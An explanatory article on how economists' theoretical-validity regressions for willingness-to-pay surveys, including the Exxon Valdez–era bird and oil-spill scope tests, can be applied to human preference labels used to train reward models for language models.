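# Theoretical-validity regressions applied to human preference labels

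## Willingness-to-pay surveys, preference labels and validity

A theoretical-validity regression is a statistical check on answers that nobody can compare with the truth. Economists use it on surveys that ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, such as a cleaner river. They regress the stated amounts on factors that should influence them, such as income, and see whether the estimated relationships run in the direction theory predicts. Developers of AI systems collect similar answers, called preference labels, when they ask people which of two language model responses they think is better. Researchers can apply the same check to these labels.

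Both fields are after something they cannot see. Bishop and Boyle (2018), in *Reliability and Validity in Nonmarket Valuation*, define a person's true willingness to pay for an improvement as the most the person could give up and be exactly as well off as without it. In symbols,

v(P, Q₀, y) = v(P, Q₁, y − WTP)

where v is the well-being a person can reach at prices P, environmental quality Q and income y, and the improvement raises quality from Q₀ to Q₁. The equals sign stands for indifference, which is a state of mind. A researcher only ever observes what people say or do. Labels have the same problem. Someone who clicks on response A may really prefer it, or may have skimmed both, or guessed at what the employer wanted, and the click looks the same in every case.

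### Asking what people would pay

Contingent valuation is a survey method that asks people what they would pay for a described change in a good that has no market price. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017) report in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* that Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the idea in 1947, that Davis's 1963 study was the first known application, and that there were 7,500 or more survey studies of this broad type by 2011. The method became openly disputed after the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when the US federal government and the State of Alaska commissioned surveys to estimate the public's losses and Exxon's consultants attacked the results.

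The OECD's *Contingent valuation method*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the usual question formats with proposed improvements to the landscape around Stonehenge. In the open-ended format, the interviewer describes the improvements and asks for the largest yearly tax increase the respondent would accept to get them. In the yes/no format, the interviewer asks whether the respondent would pay £5 a year through the same tax for the same improvements. The researcher varies this amount at random across respondents.

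Open-ended and yes/no questions each have drawbacks. An open-ended question gives the researcher a specific amount, but people seldom have to name their own price for anything, and many skip the question, write zero or give an enormous figure. Saying yes or no to a price is more like ordinary shopping, but it shows only whether a person's willingness to pay is above or below that price, say £5, so the survey needs more people. Under the right conditions, a respondent who expects the survey to influence policy does best by answering a yes/no question truthfully. Economists call such a format incentive compatible, and Johnston and colleagues note that the classic open-ended question is not. Yes/no questions also typically produce higher estimates than open-ended ones.

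Interviewers usually ask about the respondent's attitudes to the good and use of it before the valuation question, and about income, age and so on afterwards. These answers supply the variables for the regression.

### Recording which response is better

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, contains a fairly typical labeling task. Participants saw a query with two responses side by side and chose one of five options: A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better. The researchers asked for an overall preference and did not hint that more personal answers were better. They discarded incomplete pairs and judgments from participants who failed attention checks or behaved oddly, which left 821 of 972 judgments, from 87 participants.

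Rating scales differ between projects. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training language models, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work on its Claude models. The eight-point scale had no midpoint, so annotators (the people who label) had to favor one response even when they had no preference. Companies also write detailed instructions for annotators, which outsiders normally don't see. Whatever the scale, most developers reduce each judgment to a "chosen" and a "rejected" response before training.

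What they train first is a reward model, a program that assigns a single number to a response. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe one simple construction: take a language model and attach a small extra layer that outputs one score, r. The link between scores and labels is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

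Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

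It matters a good deal what influences the labels, because this procedure doesn't distinguish good reasons for choosing a response from other influences on the choice. If annotators tend to pick the response with more bullet points, the formula rewards bullet points, and further training pushes the chatbot towards using them.

### Reliability and bias

Bishop and Boyle explain accuracy with the example of an archer. Reliability is how tightly the arrows group, which corresponds to statistical variance, and validity is whether they group around the bull's-eye, which corresponds to bias.

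The error in any estimate of average willingness to pay has two parts. One comes from who happened to be sampled, and with proper sampling it averages out to zero over repeated surveys. The other, bias, comes from the method and how researchers applied it, and it need not average out to zero. The usual measure of precision is the standard error of the mean, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of respondents. Quadrupling the number of respondents halves the standard error but does not reduce bias. This seems to be a real concern for preference datasets, which can be very large, because a million labels biased in the same direction would give an extremely precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

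Researchers can test a survey's reliability by repeating it later. Contingent valuation has done rather well on this test, and Bishop and Boyle cite many studies in which repeated surveys gave similar values. But answers can change for reasons other than noise. Loureiro and Loomis found that Spaniards put a lower value on the effects of an oil spill in 2009 than in 2006, and attributed the drop to the recession in between.

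There is less evidence for labels, and it is less reassuring. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. A judgment counted as consistent if the person preferred the same response both times, however strongly. The "slightly better" judgments were so inconsistent that the researchers used only the "much better" ones in their later tests of models. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100, for near-duplicate exchanges scored by the same person. In 136 of the 683 pairs they found, the two scores differed by 15 points or more. One annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100. This is an extreme case from a set the researchers had already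 picked out as inconsistent, but it is hard to say what preference those scores could reflect.

Consistent labels are not necessarily valid. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" may give the same labels every time and still be measuring something other than what the developer intended.

### Content, criterion and construct validity

Nobody can look up the true value, so the evidence for validity has to be indirect. Bishop and Boyle sort this evidence into three kinds.

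Content validity is the degree to which every procedure in a valuation method, from defining the good to reporting the results, is suited to measuring the good's true value. People judge it from theory and experience. For example, a tax is often the realistic way to fund a public good, but many people dislike taxes, so their answers probably understate what the good is worth to them. The instruction sheet can raise a similar problem for preference labels. Lambert and colleagues ask whether paid annotators follow the instructions or their own values. If a developer wants to know what people prefer, labels from an annotator who applies the company's style guide don't measure that.

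Criterion validity is agreement with a second measure that researchers already trust. For contingent valuation that measure is usually real money, so researchers compare what one group says it would pay with what another group actually pays. Murphy and colleagues, in a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found a median ratio of stated to actual values of 1.35 and a mean of 2.60, so people overstate what they would pay, in some studies by a wide margin. For labels the natural criterion is an answer key. A developer could give annotators pairs of solutions to a mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and count how often they choose the right one. But the best test tends to be missing where people most want it. A developer with an answer key can build the training pairs automatically, as Lambert describes, and developers turn to preferences when no right answer exists. Similarly, economists would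 not need the survey if they could observe real payments for clean rivers.

To test construct validity, researchers predict how the true value should relate to other variables, then check whether the results show those relationships. For example, a bigger house should cost more, other things equal, so a statistical model of house prices that doesn't show this is suspect.

Convergent validity is the agreement between two measures of the same thing. Carson and colleagues gathered 616 estimates from 83 studies that had valued a good both by survey and from people's behavior, such as what they spend on travel to a park. Under one set of assumptions, the survey values averaged 0.89 times the behavioral ones. Bishop and Boyle find this encouraging because the methods are so different. The agreement doesn't prove that the surveys are valid, since both methods could be off in the same direction.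 To test preference labels this way, one can ask an annotator to rate two responses separately and also compare them directly, then check whether the higher-rated response wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) examined this kind of consistency and reported contradictions in both human and AI feedback.

The other version is theoretical validity, the degree to which a measure varies with other variables in the way theory predicts for the thing being measured. In a contingent valuation survey, fewer people should agree to pay £50 than £5. For preference labels, if two responses differ only in that one contains a factual error, annotators should choose the correct one more often.

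### How a regression tests theoretical validity

A regression is an equation that predicts one quantity from several others, with numbers chosen to make the prediction errors small overall. For an open-ended survey it might be

stated amount = a + b × income + c × visits + error

Here b and c are coefficients. Among people who visit the site equally often, b is the difference in the stated amount associated with one more unit of income. Suppose b is 30 pence for each extra £1,000 of income. Its standard error indicates how much that figure would typically change if the researcher drew a fresh sample. If the standard error is 10 pence, b is three standard errors from zero. By convention, anything beyond about two is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it. R-squared is the share of the variation in stated amounts that the equation accounts for. If R-squared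 is 0.15, the other 85% is due to unmeasured factors and noise.

The OECD chapter describes the standard test as regressing estimated willingness to pay on its supposed determinants, then checking that the coefficients are significant and have the expected sign and size. Determinants are the variables that should matter according to theory, and each has an expected sign of positive, negative or zero.

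Yes/no answers call for a slightly different equation. A common one gives the probability of a yes at price t as

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − βt)))

and the median willingness to pay is then α/β. If α is 2 and β is 0.2 per pound, about 73% of people say yes at £5 and half of them at £10. This is the same curve as the one behind reward models, with α − βt in place of the difference between two scores. A regression of labels on the differences between two responses is therefore, as a piece of statistics, a close relative of a regression of survey votes on price.

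Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, applied the economists' framework to language models' own answers rather than to people's labels. They had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at annual taxes between $20 and $3,000. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year for a household earning $75,000, which is a clear failure of theoretical validity. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra responded to price as expected, with yes votes falling to 0% and 8% at the highest tax, but the values implied by their votes were still roughly four and six times the human averages.

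For Alexander and Kling, theoretical validity requires a language model's answers to respond in the right direction to what ought to matter and to ignore what ought not to. Both requirements make sense for preference labels. In a regression of labels on the properties of responses, correctness should have a positive coefficient, and a response's position on the left or right of the screen should have a coefficient of zero. For some other properties, it takes some argument to say what theory predicts. Machine-learning researchers have run many such regressions, generally for other purposes, such as finding out what a reward model will pick up. Their results can still be read the way economists read survey results, as a test of whether the labels respond to the determinants that theory says they should.

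## Regressing willingness to pay on income, attitudes and the good

A regression can test theoretical validity only if the researcher knows which signs to expect, and some expected signs have much better support than others. A few follow from the definition of willingness to pay. Researchers include most of the other variables because it seems reasonable that they would matter.

### What the definition implies

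Willingness to pay (WTP) is the payment that satisfies the indifference condition, v(P, Q₀, y) = v(P, Q₁, y − WTP). A survey respondent gains by voting yes to the improvement at a price below their WTP and loses by voting yes at a price above it. The share of yes votes at any price is therefore the share of people whose WTP is at least that high. This share can't rise with the price, because anyone who would pay a higher price would also pay a lower one. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, treat the graph of yes votes against price as a demand curve.

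The condition also implies something about scope, the amount of the good. Suppose a larger improvement would raise quality to Q₂, and a person gets it for WTP₁, the most they would have paid for the smaller one. Unless they dislike the extra quality, they are at least as well off as before:

v(P, Q₂, y − WTP₁) ≥ v(P, Q₁, y − WTP₁) = v(P, Q₀, y)

Someone who would pay WTP₁ for a smaller improvement would pay at least WTP₁ for a larger one. A scope test checks this by comparing the values that people give to a smaller and a larger amount of the same good. The prediction is only that the larger amount should not get a lower value, because someone might be satisfied with the smaller improvement and care nothing for the rest. To predict a higher value, the researcher has to assume that people still want more of the good over the range in the survey, and even this assumption doesn't imply how much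 higher the value should be.

Income is less straightforward. Carson and Hanemann work with a family of formulas for v in which WTP can fall, stay the same or rise with income, depending on the value of one parameter. In one of these formulas, well-being depends on the logarithm of income, and

WTP = y × (1 − exp(−α/β))

where α is the gain in well-being from the improvement and β is the weight on log income. If α/β is 0.01, a household with an income of $50,000 would pay about $500, and a household with twice the income would pay twice as much. Economists usually expect a positive coefficient on income because they assume that the good is normal, meaning that people want more of it as they get richer. This assumption is about the good, and the indifference condition doesn't supply it.

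An income elasticity is the percentage change in WTP that goes with a 1% rise in income. With a constant elasticity of 0.3, WTP is proportional to income raised to the power 0.3, so doubling income multiplies WTP by 2^0.3, or about 1.23. A household that would pay $50 would pay about $62 at twice the income, and only about $100 at ten times the income. A researcher can estimate the elasticity by regressing the log of the stated amount on the log of income and taking the coefficient on log income. Carson and Hanemann report that surveys about environmental goods usually find a positive elasticity well below one, though economists have argued about whether such low figures make sense.

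### Expectations that rest on intuition

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) acknowledge in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* that economic theory often gives little guidance on which variables to include, apart from income and prices. They took their other variables from earlier surveys, which suggested that WTP depends on people's knowledge of the good, their attitudes to the environment, and characteristics such as age and education.

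These expectations are plausible, though they don't follow from the indifference condition, which holds for any preferences a person has. People who visit a lake benefit from cleaner water in ways other people don't, and people who live nearby can visit more cheaply. Someone who thinks pollution is a serious problem will probably pay more to reduce it. But a person who lives a thousand miles from the lake and never intends to go there could value it more than the neighbors do without being inconsistent.

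Knowledge is perhaps the hardest variable to interpret. Desvousges and colleagues expected people who had read or heard more about oil spills to be more willing to pay to prevent the damage, but in one of their surveys these people were significantly less likely to accept the price they were offered. The researchers then suggested that better-informed people might know more about how well coasts recover. That could be true, but if a positive coefficient and a negative one both count as reasonable, the coefficient doesn't test anything, so it matters that researchers write down the expected signs before they see the data.

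### Open-ended amounts and the Tobit model

An ordinary regression is poorly suited to the many zeros in open-ended answers. It fits a straight line, which can predict negative payments for people with low incomes or little interest in the good. The zeros also tend to flatten the line, because a person who is slightly uninterested and a person who is completely uninterested both answer zero.

The Tobit model deals with this by assuming that each person has an underlying amount that can go below zero:

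underlying amount = a + b × income + c × attitude + σu

Here u is random variation that follows the standard normal distribution, and σ scales it to dollars. The person states the underlying amount if it is positive and zero if it is negative.

To fit the model, a computer tries different values for a, b, c and σ and calculates how probable they make each answer. For someone who wrote $40, this is the height of that person's bell curve at $40. For someone who wrote zero, it is the area under the curve to the left of zero. The computer chooses the values that make the full set of answers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

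Suppose σ is $40. A person with a predicted underlying amount of $20 has a 31% chance of writing zero, while a person with a predicted amount of $60 has a 7% chance. A variable that raises WTP therefore increases the amounts people write and reduces the number who write zero. The Tobit model uses both effects to estimate one coefficient.

The bell curve is a strong assumption because real answers tend to bunch at round numbers and include a few very large ones. In a survey about protecting birds, described below, Desvousges and colleagues fitted Tobit models whose averages and values of σ imply that roughly 35% to 40% of people would state zero, but only 17% of the usable answers were zeros. The signs of the coefficients may still be right, but it would be unwise to rely on their exact size.

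Some respondents also write zero for reasons unrelated to how much they value the good, such as thinking the oil companies should pay. Researchers call these answers protest zeros, and usually identify them with a follow-up question and exclude them. Desvousges and colleagues removed 95 of the 241 zeros in the bird survey as protest zeros.

### Yes/no answers, probit and logit

For yes/no answers, economists go back to the comparison between having the improvement and keeping the money. They assume that each person knows their own preferences, but that researchers can't observe everything that goes into them. The unobserved part, η, looks random from the outside. In the simplest version, a person says yes at price t if

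α − βt + η ≥ 0

If η follows the standard bell curve, the probability of a yes is the area under the curve to the left of α − βt, which gives the probit model. If η follows the logistic distribution, which has a similar shape but slightly heavier tails, the result is the logit formula from the previous section. The two models usually lead to similar conclusions.

To include income or attitudes, the researcher replaces α with a sum such as a + b × income + c × attitude. The coefficients are hard to interpret directly because they measure a variable's effect relative to the size of η. Dividing them by β converts them into money. If c is 0.5 and β is 0.01 per dollar, people with the attitude would pay $50 more than otherwise similar people without it. When price has little influence on the answers, β is close to zero and these dollar figures can be very large.

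### A hundred times as many birds

Desvousges and colleagues ran the best-known failed scope test. Exxon hired their group, at the Research Triangle Institute, to study the method after the Exxon Valdez spill. Boyle, a co-author, later wrote that Exxon did not pressure the group or guide its choice of topics, though the researchers knew their findings might be used in court.

In May and June 1991, recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia and asked them to fill in a 10- to 12-minute questionnaire. In one questionnaire, respondents read that ducks, geese and other migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil in the Central Flyway, a migration route across the United States. New regulations would make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets, and consumers would pay for the nets through higher prices. Respondents then stated the most their household "would agree to pay" each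 year, a phrase used because people in pretests had found "willing to pay" confusing. Each respondent read that the nets would prevent about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year, with the number chosen at random. The versions otherwise differed in substance only in the percentage of the bird population that this number represented.

About 400 people completed each version. The researchers removed 29% of the answers, most of them because they contained no number. The rest were protests, amounts that were very large relative to income, or outliers. The average among the remaining answers was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so protecting a hundred times as many birds raised the average by 10%. The median was $25 in all three versions.

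A second questionnaire asked about oil spills. One version described local response centers that would prevent 90% of the environmental damage from spills of less than 50,000 gallons. The other version added regional centers that would prevent 75% of the damage from larger spills. About 400 people answered each version as an open-ended question, and about 400 others answered each as a yes/no question.

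The researchers fitted Tobit models to the open-ended answers and probit models to the yes/no answers, then used them to estimate average WTP. To get standard errors, they drew 1,000 new samples at random from their own data and fitted the models again each time. These are the results from the linear models, which fitted better than the logarithmic ones:

| Survey | Version | People in the regression | Average WTP | Standard error |
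|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, open-ended | 2,000 deaths prevented | 267 | $59 | $11 |
| Birds, open-ended | 20,000 deaths prevented | 271 | $59 | $7 |
| Birds, open-ended | 200,000 deaths prevented | 264 | $71 | $10 |
| Oil spills, open-ended | Small spills | 263 | $129 | $15 |
| Oil spills, open-ended | All spills | 272 | $81 | $9 |
| Oil spills, yes/no | Small spills | 365 | $240 | $85 |
| Oil spills, yes/no | All spills | 375 | $354 | $126 |

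Desvousges and colleagues concluded that theoretical validity failed in all three experiments. This seems too simple, because the results are quite different.

The bird estimates rise by $12 between the smallest and the largest number, which is less than one standard error of the difference. In the logarithmic models the averages were $81, $80 and $123, and the increase was only marginally significant. The researchers calculated that the $12 difference would have been significant with about 1,000 usable answers per version. So the surveys don't rule out a small response to scope. They also don't contradict the weak form of the prediction, that people value the larger amount at least as much as the smaller one. But if people would pay $59 to save 2,000 birds, it is hard to believe they would pay only $12 more to save another 198,000.

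The open-ended question about oil spills produced a more serious failure. The program for all spills included everything in the program for small spills, yet people valued it at $48 less, a difference of 2.7 standard errors. This contradicts even the weak form of the prediction, unless people thought the additional centers would do harm or the bigger program was less likely to work.

In the yes/no version, the estimate was higher for the larger program, as theory predicts, but the standard errors were so large that the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. The researchers estimated that they would have needed about three times as many people. Carson and Hanemann warn against reading much into a scope test that is too small to detect a plausible difference, and this looks like one.

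### The response to price

The yes/no survey also allows a test of the prediction about price. Each respondent saw one of six prices, chosen at random. The percentages who said yes were:

| Price | Small spills | All spills |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 69% | 67% |
| $25 | 57% | 66% |
| $50 | 52% | 57% |
| $100 | 56% | 49% |
| $250 | 33% | 36% |
| $1,000 | 30% | 38% |

Support falls as the price rises, except for one small reversal in each column. With about 65 people at each price, each percentage has a standard error of around six points, so the reversals are not a concern.

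The answers at $1,000 are more worrying. About a third of people agreed to pay this much, even though the median answer to the open-ended question was $50 for both programs. This pattern, which economists call a fat tail, has a large effect on the estimated average, because the average depends on how much more than $1,000 the model assumes these people would pay. The response to price therefore has the expected sign, but its size is hard to believe. A regression table that reported only a significant negative coefficient on price would not show this problem.

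### Income and attitudes in the same surveys

Desvousges and colleagues also ran the more usual kind of theoretical-validity regression, with income, attitudes and experience as determinants. Most coefficients had the expected sign, though few were significant when all the variables were in the regression at once.

In the final models of the bird survey, people who agreed that any death of migratory waterfowl is a serious problem would pay more than people who did not, by $62 in the version with 2,000 birds, $39 with 20,000 and $44 with 200,000. In the same three versions, people who had hunted waterfowl would pay $112, $42 and $67 more than people who had not. All six coefficients were significant, one only at the 10% level. In the open-ended survey about oil spills, people with strong views about preserving the environment would pay $70 more for the small-spills program and $42 more for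 the all-spills program, though the second figure was significant only at the 10% level.

The yes/no survey was less consistent. The same environmental views added $46 (not significant) to WTP for the small-spills program and $723 (highly significant) for the all-spills program. These views are unlikely to matter sixteen times as much for one program as for the other. Price had so little influence on the answers that converting the coefficients into dollars inflates them.

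The results for income depended on the survey and the model. In the linear models, income had a positive coefficient in all three bird versions and both open-ended oil-spill versions, but it was significant only in the oil-spill versions. In the yes/no survey, income was barely significant for the all-spills program and insignificant for the other program.

The logarithmic models of the bird survey gave income a negative coefficient, which the researchers described as unexpected. This is less strange than it looks because, for small amounts, these models predict the fraction of income that a person would pay. A negative coefficient means that richer people would pay a smaller fraction, as an income elasticity below one implies, though they could still pay more in dollars. The sign to expect for a coefficient therefore depends on what the equation predicts.

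If the researchers had used only the version with 20,000 birds, they could have reported that WTP was higher among hunters, people worried about bird deaths and people who had read more about waterfowl. These results would have looked like reasonable support for theoretical validity. But the researchers could not have discovered that the number of birds made almost no difference, because a regression can only test the response to something that varies in the data, and everyone in that version read the same number.

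The attitude question may help explain the result. Someone who thinks that any death is serious might be paying to support a principle, and the principle is the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. This is only a guess, but it shows how answers could depend strongly on who the respondent is and hardly at all on what the survey offers. Preference labels could have the same problem, varying sensibly with annotators' traits while depending little on whether a response is correct.

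### Was the survey to blame?

The argument about scope began before the Exxon Valdez spill. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the psychologist Kahneman raised the problem at a US Environmental Protection Agency workshop in 1984. Researchers who used the method took him seriously, but they blamed the design and administration of the surveys rather than the limits of human thinking. For example, respondents might confuse the good with a larger or smaller one, and value all the birds on the flyway when asked only about those in the ponds. They might also treat a poorly described good as a symbol of something larger, such as the environment in general.

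Carson and Hanemann's more specific criticism of the bird survey is that it described the deaths as percentages of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the Central Flyway as well as in absolute numbers: "much less than 1 percent" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1 percent" for 20,000 and "about 2 percent" for 200,000. Respondents who paid attention to the percentages would have seen three tiny effects on the population. Carson and Hanemann also cite a later version of the survey by Hanemann and Felipe Vasquez, in which people valued an effect on 10% of the population significantly more than an effect on 1%.

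This is a good reply for the birds. The researchers deliberately included percentages because people in earlier focus groups often worked them out for themselves, and the percentages may well have hidden the difference that the survey was supposed to test. The reply doesn't explain the result for oil spills, where the questionnaire described the larger program as an addition to the smaller one. Carson and Hanemann mention that scope tests sometimes fail because respondents doubt that the larger program would work. The regional centers would have prevented 75% of the damage from large spills, while the local centers would have prevented 90% of the damage from small ones. Some people may therefore have found the combined program less convincing, though the survey provides no direct evidence of this.

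Another possible explanation is that the survey was done too cheaply. Shoppers filling in a form on a mall bench may not think as hard as people who talk to a trained interviewer at home. The researchers replied that they had tested the questionnaire thoroughly, and that they only needed comparable groups, not a representative sample of the country. Random assignment did give them comparable groups, but it doesn't ensure that respondents read the questions carefully.

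Whitehead, Haab and Huang (1998), in *Part‐Whole Bias in Contingent Valuation*, tested whether inexpensive survey methods explain why some contingent valuation surveys fail scope tests. They used a telephone survey, which is relatively inexpensive, to ask about improving the water in the Albemarle and Pamlico Sounds in North Carolina. The survey passed, because its estimates of willingness to pay were sensitive to the scope of the policy. They concluded that inexpensive methods may not be why some other surveys had failed. Their result supports contingent valuation in general, but it also makes those failures harder to explain.

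Other surveys have passed similar tests. Desvousges and colleagues describe one by Boyle and Bishop, who asked two groups of people what they would pay to prevent the extinction of the bald eagle in Wisconsin. One group valued the eagles without conditions, while the other had to assume that the eagles would live only in remote places where nobody could see them. The second group gave lower values that were still above zero, as one would expect if people care both about seeing eagles and about their existence.

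Carson reviewed many scope tests in 1997 and found that surveys usually pass. Failures tend to occur in particular circumstances, such as when payment is voluntary or the survey is about small changes in low risks. According to the OECD chapter, however, Hausman was still worried about insensitivity to scope in 2012, and concluded from his own selective review that respondents "invent their answers on the fly".

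### How much a regression should explain

Researchers have also looked for rules about what makes a regression satisfactory. The best known, from Mitchell and Carson's 1989 book on contingent valuation as quoted by Desvousges and colleagues, is that one must question the reliability of a study that fails to reach an R-squared of at least 0.15 "using only a few key variables". The idea is that a very low R-squared may mean that much of the variation is error.

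Desvousges and colleagues call the minimum R-squared of 0.15 arbitrary, and it is hard to see why 0.15 should be acceptable but not 0.14. People can also have real preferences for reasons a short questionnaire doesn't pick up. A low R-squared is therefore a reason to look more closely at the answers, but it doesn't prove they are meaningless.

The rule has also become harder to apply. The usual R-squared is meant for ordinary regression, and Tobit, probit and logit models need substitutes that don't mean quite the same thing. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Single-Bound Contingent Valuation*, note that a single yes/no question has become the preferred format, so most new studies will have to use the substitutes.

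Desvousges and colleagues report one such substitute for their open-ended surveys. In the linear models with all the variables, it was between 0.07 and 0.14 for the three bird versions, 0.06 for the small-spills program and 0.21 for the all-spills program. If we apply the 0.15 rule loosely to these figures, only the all-spills regression passes. But people valued the all-spills program at less than one of its own parts, so a regression can evidently fit respectably within one version of a survey even when the results fail badly between versions.

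In 1993 a panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended a simpler method, cross-tabulations that report WTP separately for different groups of respondents. The panel's list of variables for grouping respondents included income, distance from the site, knowledge of the site and visits to it, attitudes to the environment and to big business, and whether people had understood the task and believed the scenario.

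Cross-tabulations are easy to read and require no assumptions about how the answers are distributed, but they compare groups without holding other variables constant. If visitors to a lake would pay $30 more than other people, this could be because they use the lake or because they have higher incomes. A regression with both variables can separate the two explanations if the sample includes enough high-income non-visitors and low-income visitors.

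## What a passed or failed test shows about a survey

Suppose that in a survey, fewer people say yes at higher prices, the larger program gets the higher value, and richer people say they would pay more. Theory predicts that answers measuring willingness to pay (WTP) will vary with price, scope and income in these directions. The results don't prove that the answers measure WTP, because answers that measure something else might vary in the same way. They do support the survey's validity, and the support is stronger the less likely such results would be if people had something other than WTP in mind.

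A failed test shows that the answers don't measure WTP only if the prediction's other assumptions hold. The prediction about income also assumes that the good is normal, that people reported their incomes accurately, that the sample is large enough to reveal the effect, and that respondents believed what the survey told them. If any of these assumptions is false, the answers may fail the test even though they measure WTP.

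A survey could also fail the test because the theory is wrong. Zawojska and Czajkowski (2015), in *Re-examining empirical evidence on contingent valuation*, point out that people don't always follow economists' theory of demand even when they spend real money, especially on unfamiliar goods. A survey that captured their preferences perfectly could therefore fail. Answers can also agree with the theory and still differ from what people would actually do. For both reasons, Zawojska and Czajkowski concentrate on comparisons with actual behavior. This makes sense where such comparisons exist, but there is usually no behavior to observe for a good that nobody uses.

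### The right pattern at the wrong level

Suppose everyone states three times what they would really pay. In a regression of stated amounts on income and visits, every coefficient triples and so does every standard error. The signs, the significance levels and the R-squared stay exactly the same. If the researcher uses logarithms instead, then

log(stated amount) = log(3) + log(true amount)

so the exaggeration ends up in the constant, and the income elasticity doesn't change either.

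The same thing happens with yes/no answers. If people vote as though the good were worth three times its true value to them, the probability of a yes at price t becomes

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α − (β/3)t)))

With α at 2 and β at 0.2 per pound, the true median is £10 but the survey's estimate is £30. Support still falls as the price rises, and a scope test can't detect the inflation because the values of the smaller and larger amounts both triple. Such inflation is plausible, since Murphy and colleagues found a mean ratio of stated to actual values of 2.60. It is less of a worry for preference labels, because a label that records only which response is better has no level to inflate.

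In a 1979 experiment, the relative sizes of people's answers were very stable, but the dollar amounts they implied were close to arbitrary. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, describe how two of them, with Fischhoff, asked people to rate the loss to society from one death from a given cause as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard loss was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. If people had dollar values in mind, the second group's multiples should have been a hundred times as large as the first group's, but they were almost identical. The first group rated a death from alcohol at 0.91 times the standard and the second at 0.89 times, which works out at $910,000 and $8,900. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' average multiples correlated at 0.94.

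A regression on either group's answers would have found much the same determinants, but it would not have revealed that the two groups' dollar values differed by a factor of 100. Gregory and his co-authors conclude that people may have strong and consistent views about such things without thinking of them in dollar terms. The task was extreme in that it gave people a dollar figure and invited them to use it, but a yes/no survey also gives people a dollar figure.

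It is easier to detect answers that are too high by a fixed amount. Suppose cleaning lake A is worth $10 to people, and cleaning lake B as well is worth another $15, but everyone adds $20 to any answer for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause. One group says $30 for lake A. A second group, told that lake A is already being cleaned at their expense, says $35 for lake B. A third group says $45 for both lakes. The first two answers add up to $65, so something is wrong. Economists call this an adding-up test. (Answers that were all three times too high would pass it, because $30 plus $45 is $75.)

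Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, argued that surveys need tests like this to be credible because there are no market outcomes to compare them with. They knew of no survey that had passed, and they concluded that the method was unsuitable for assessing damages or for cost-benefit analysis. Defenders of the method replied that the surveys tested were badly done. The adding-up test is demanding because it requires the answers to match an exact sum, whereas an ordinary scope test only requires the larger amount to get the higher value. The second group also has to accept a rather artificial story about what it has already paid for. Still, a researcher who wants to use the dollar figures in court needs more than evidence that the values change in the right direction.

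### Economic values or attitudes

Attitude variables are often the best predictors in these regressions, and researchers have counted this as evidence of theoretical validity. Critics reply that attitudes would predict the answers even if the answers were not economic values. In *Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*, Kahneman, Ritov and colleagues (1993) asked people what they would pay to prevent or remedy various threats to public health or the environment. The average amounts for 16 issues were highly correlated with other measures of attitude, including a rating of each threat's importance. Kahneman and colleagues concluded that the dollar answers were better described as expressions of attitudes than as economic values.

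The correlation alone doesn't show this. People who were really reporting their WTP would presumably also pay more to deal with threats they considered more important, so both accounts predict the result. Averages over many people also hide a lot of individual variation. The correlation does show that a researcher can't use an attitude coefficient to rule out the attitude account.

In the same study, people were willing to pay significantly more when the survey attributed a harm to humans than when it attributed the harm to nature, though the difference was not large. If WTP depends only on the change in environmental quality, the cause should have a coefficient of zero. Gregory and colleagues stress that a valid method must also pass this kind of test, which checks that irrelevant variables don't affect the answers. But the definition of WTP doesn't restrict what people can care about, and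 some people may prefer to spend money on undoing human damage, even though a court may regard the cause as irrelevant to the size of the loss.

The form of the question is a better example of something that should not matter. Gregory and colleagues cite experiments by Irwin and others that compared cleaner air with better consumer goods, such as a camera. When people stated what they would pay for each, their answers favored the consumer goods, but when they chose between the two, they favored cleaner air. This reversal is hard to explain by what people value. Gregory and colleagues think that people construct a value when a survey asks for one, using whatever cues it provides. If so, there was no existing dollar value for the survey to measure.

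Interested parties have paid for research on both sides of this dispute. Kahneman and colleagues received support from a Chevron grant for research on risk assessment. Carson (2012) recounts that the State of Alaska funded a survey after the Exxon Valdez spill, in which he and his colleagues estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill.

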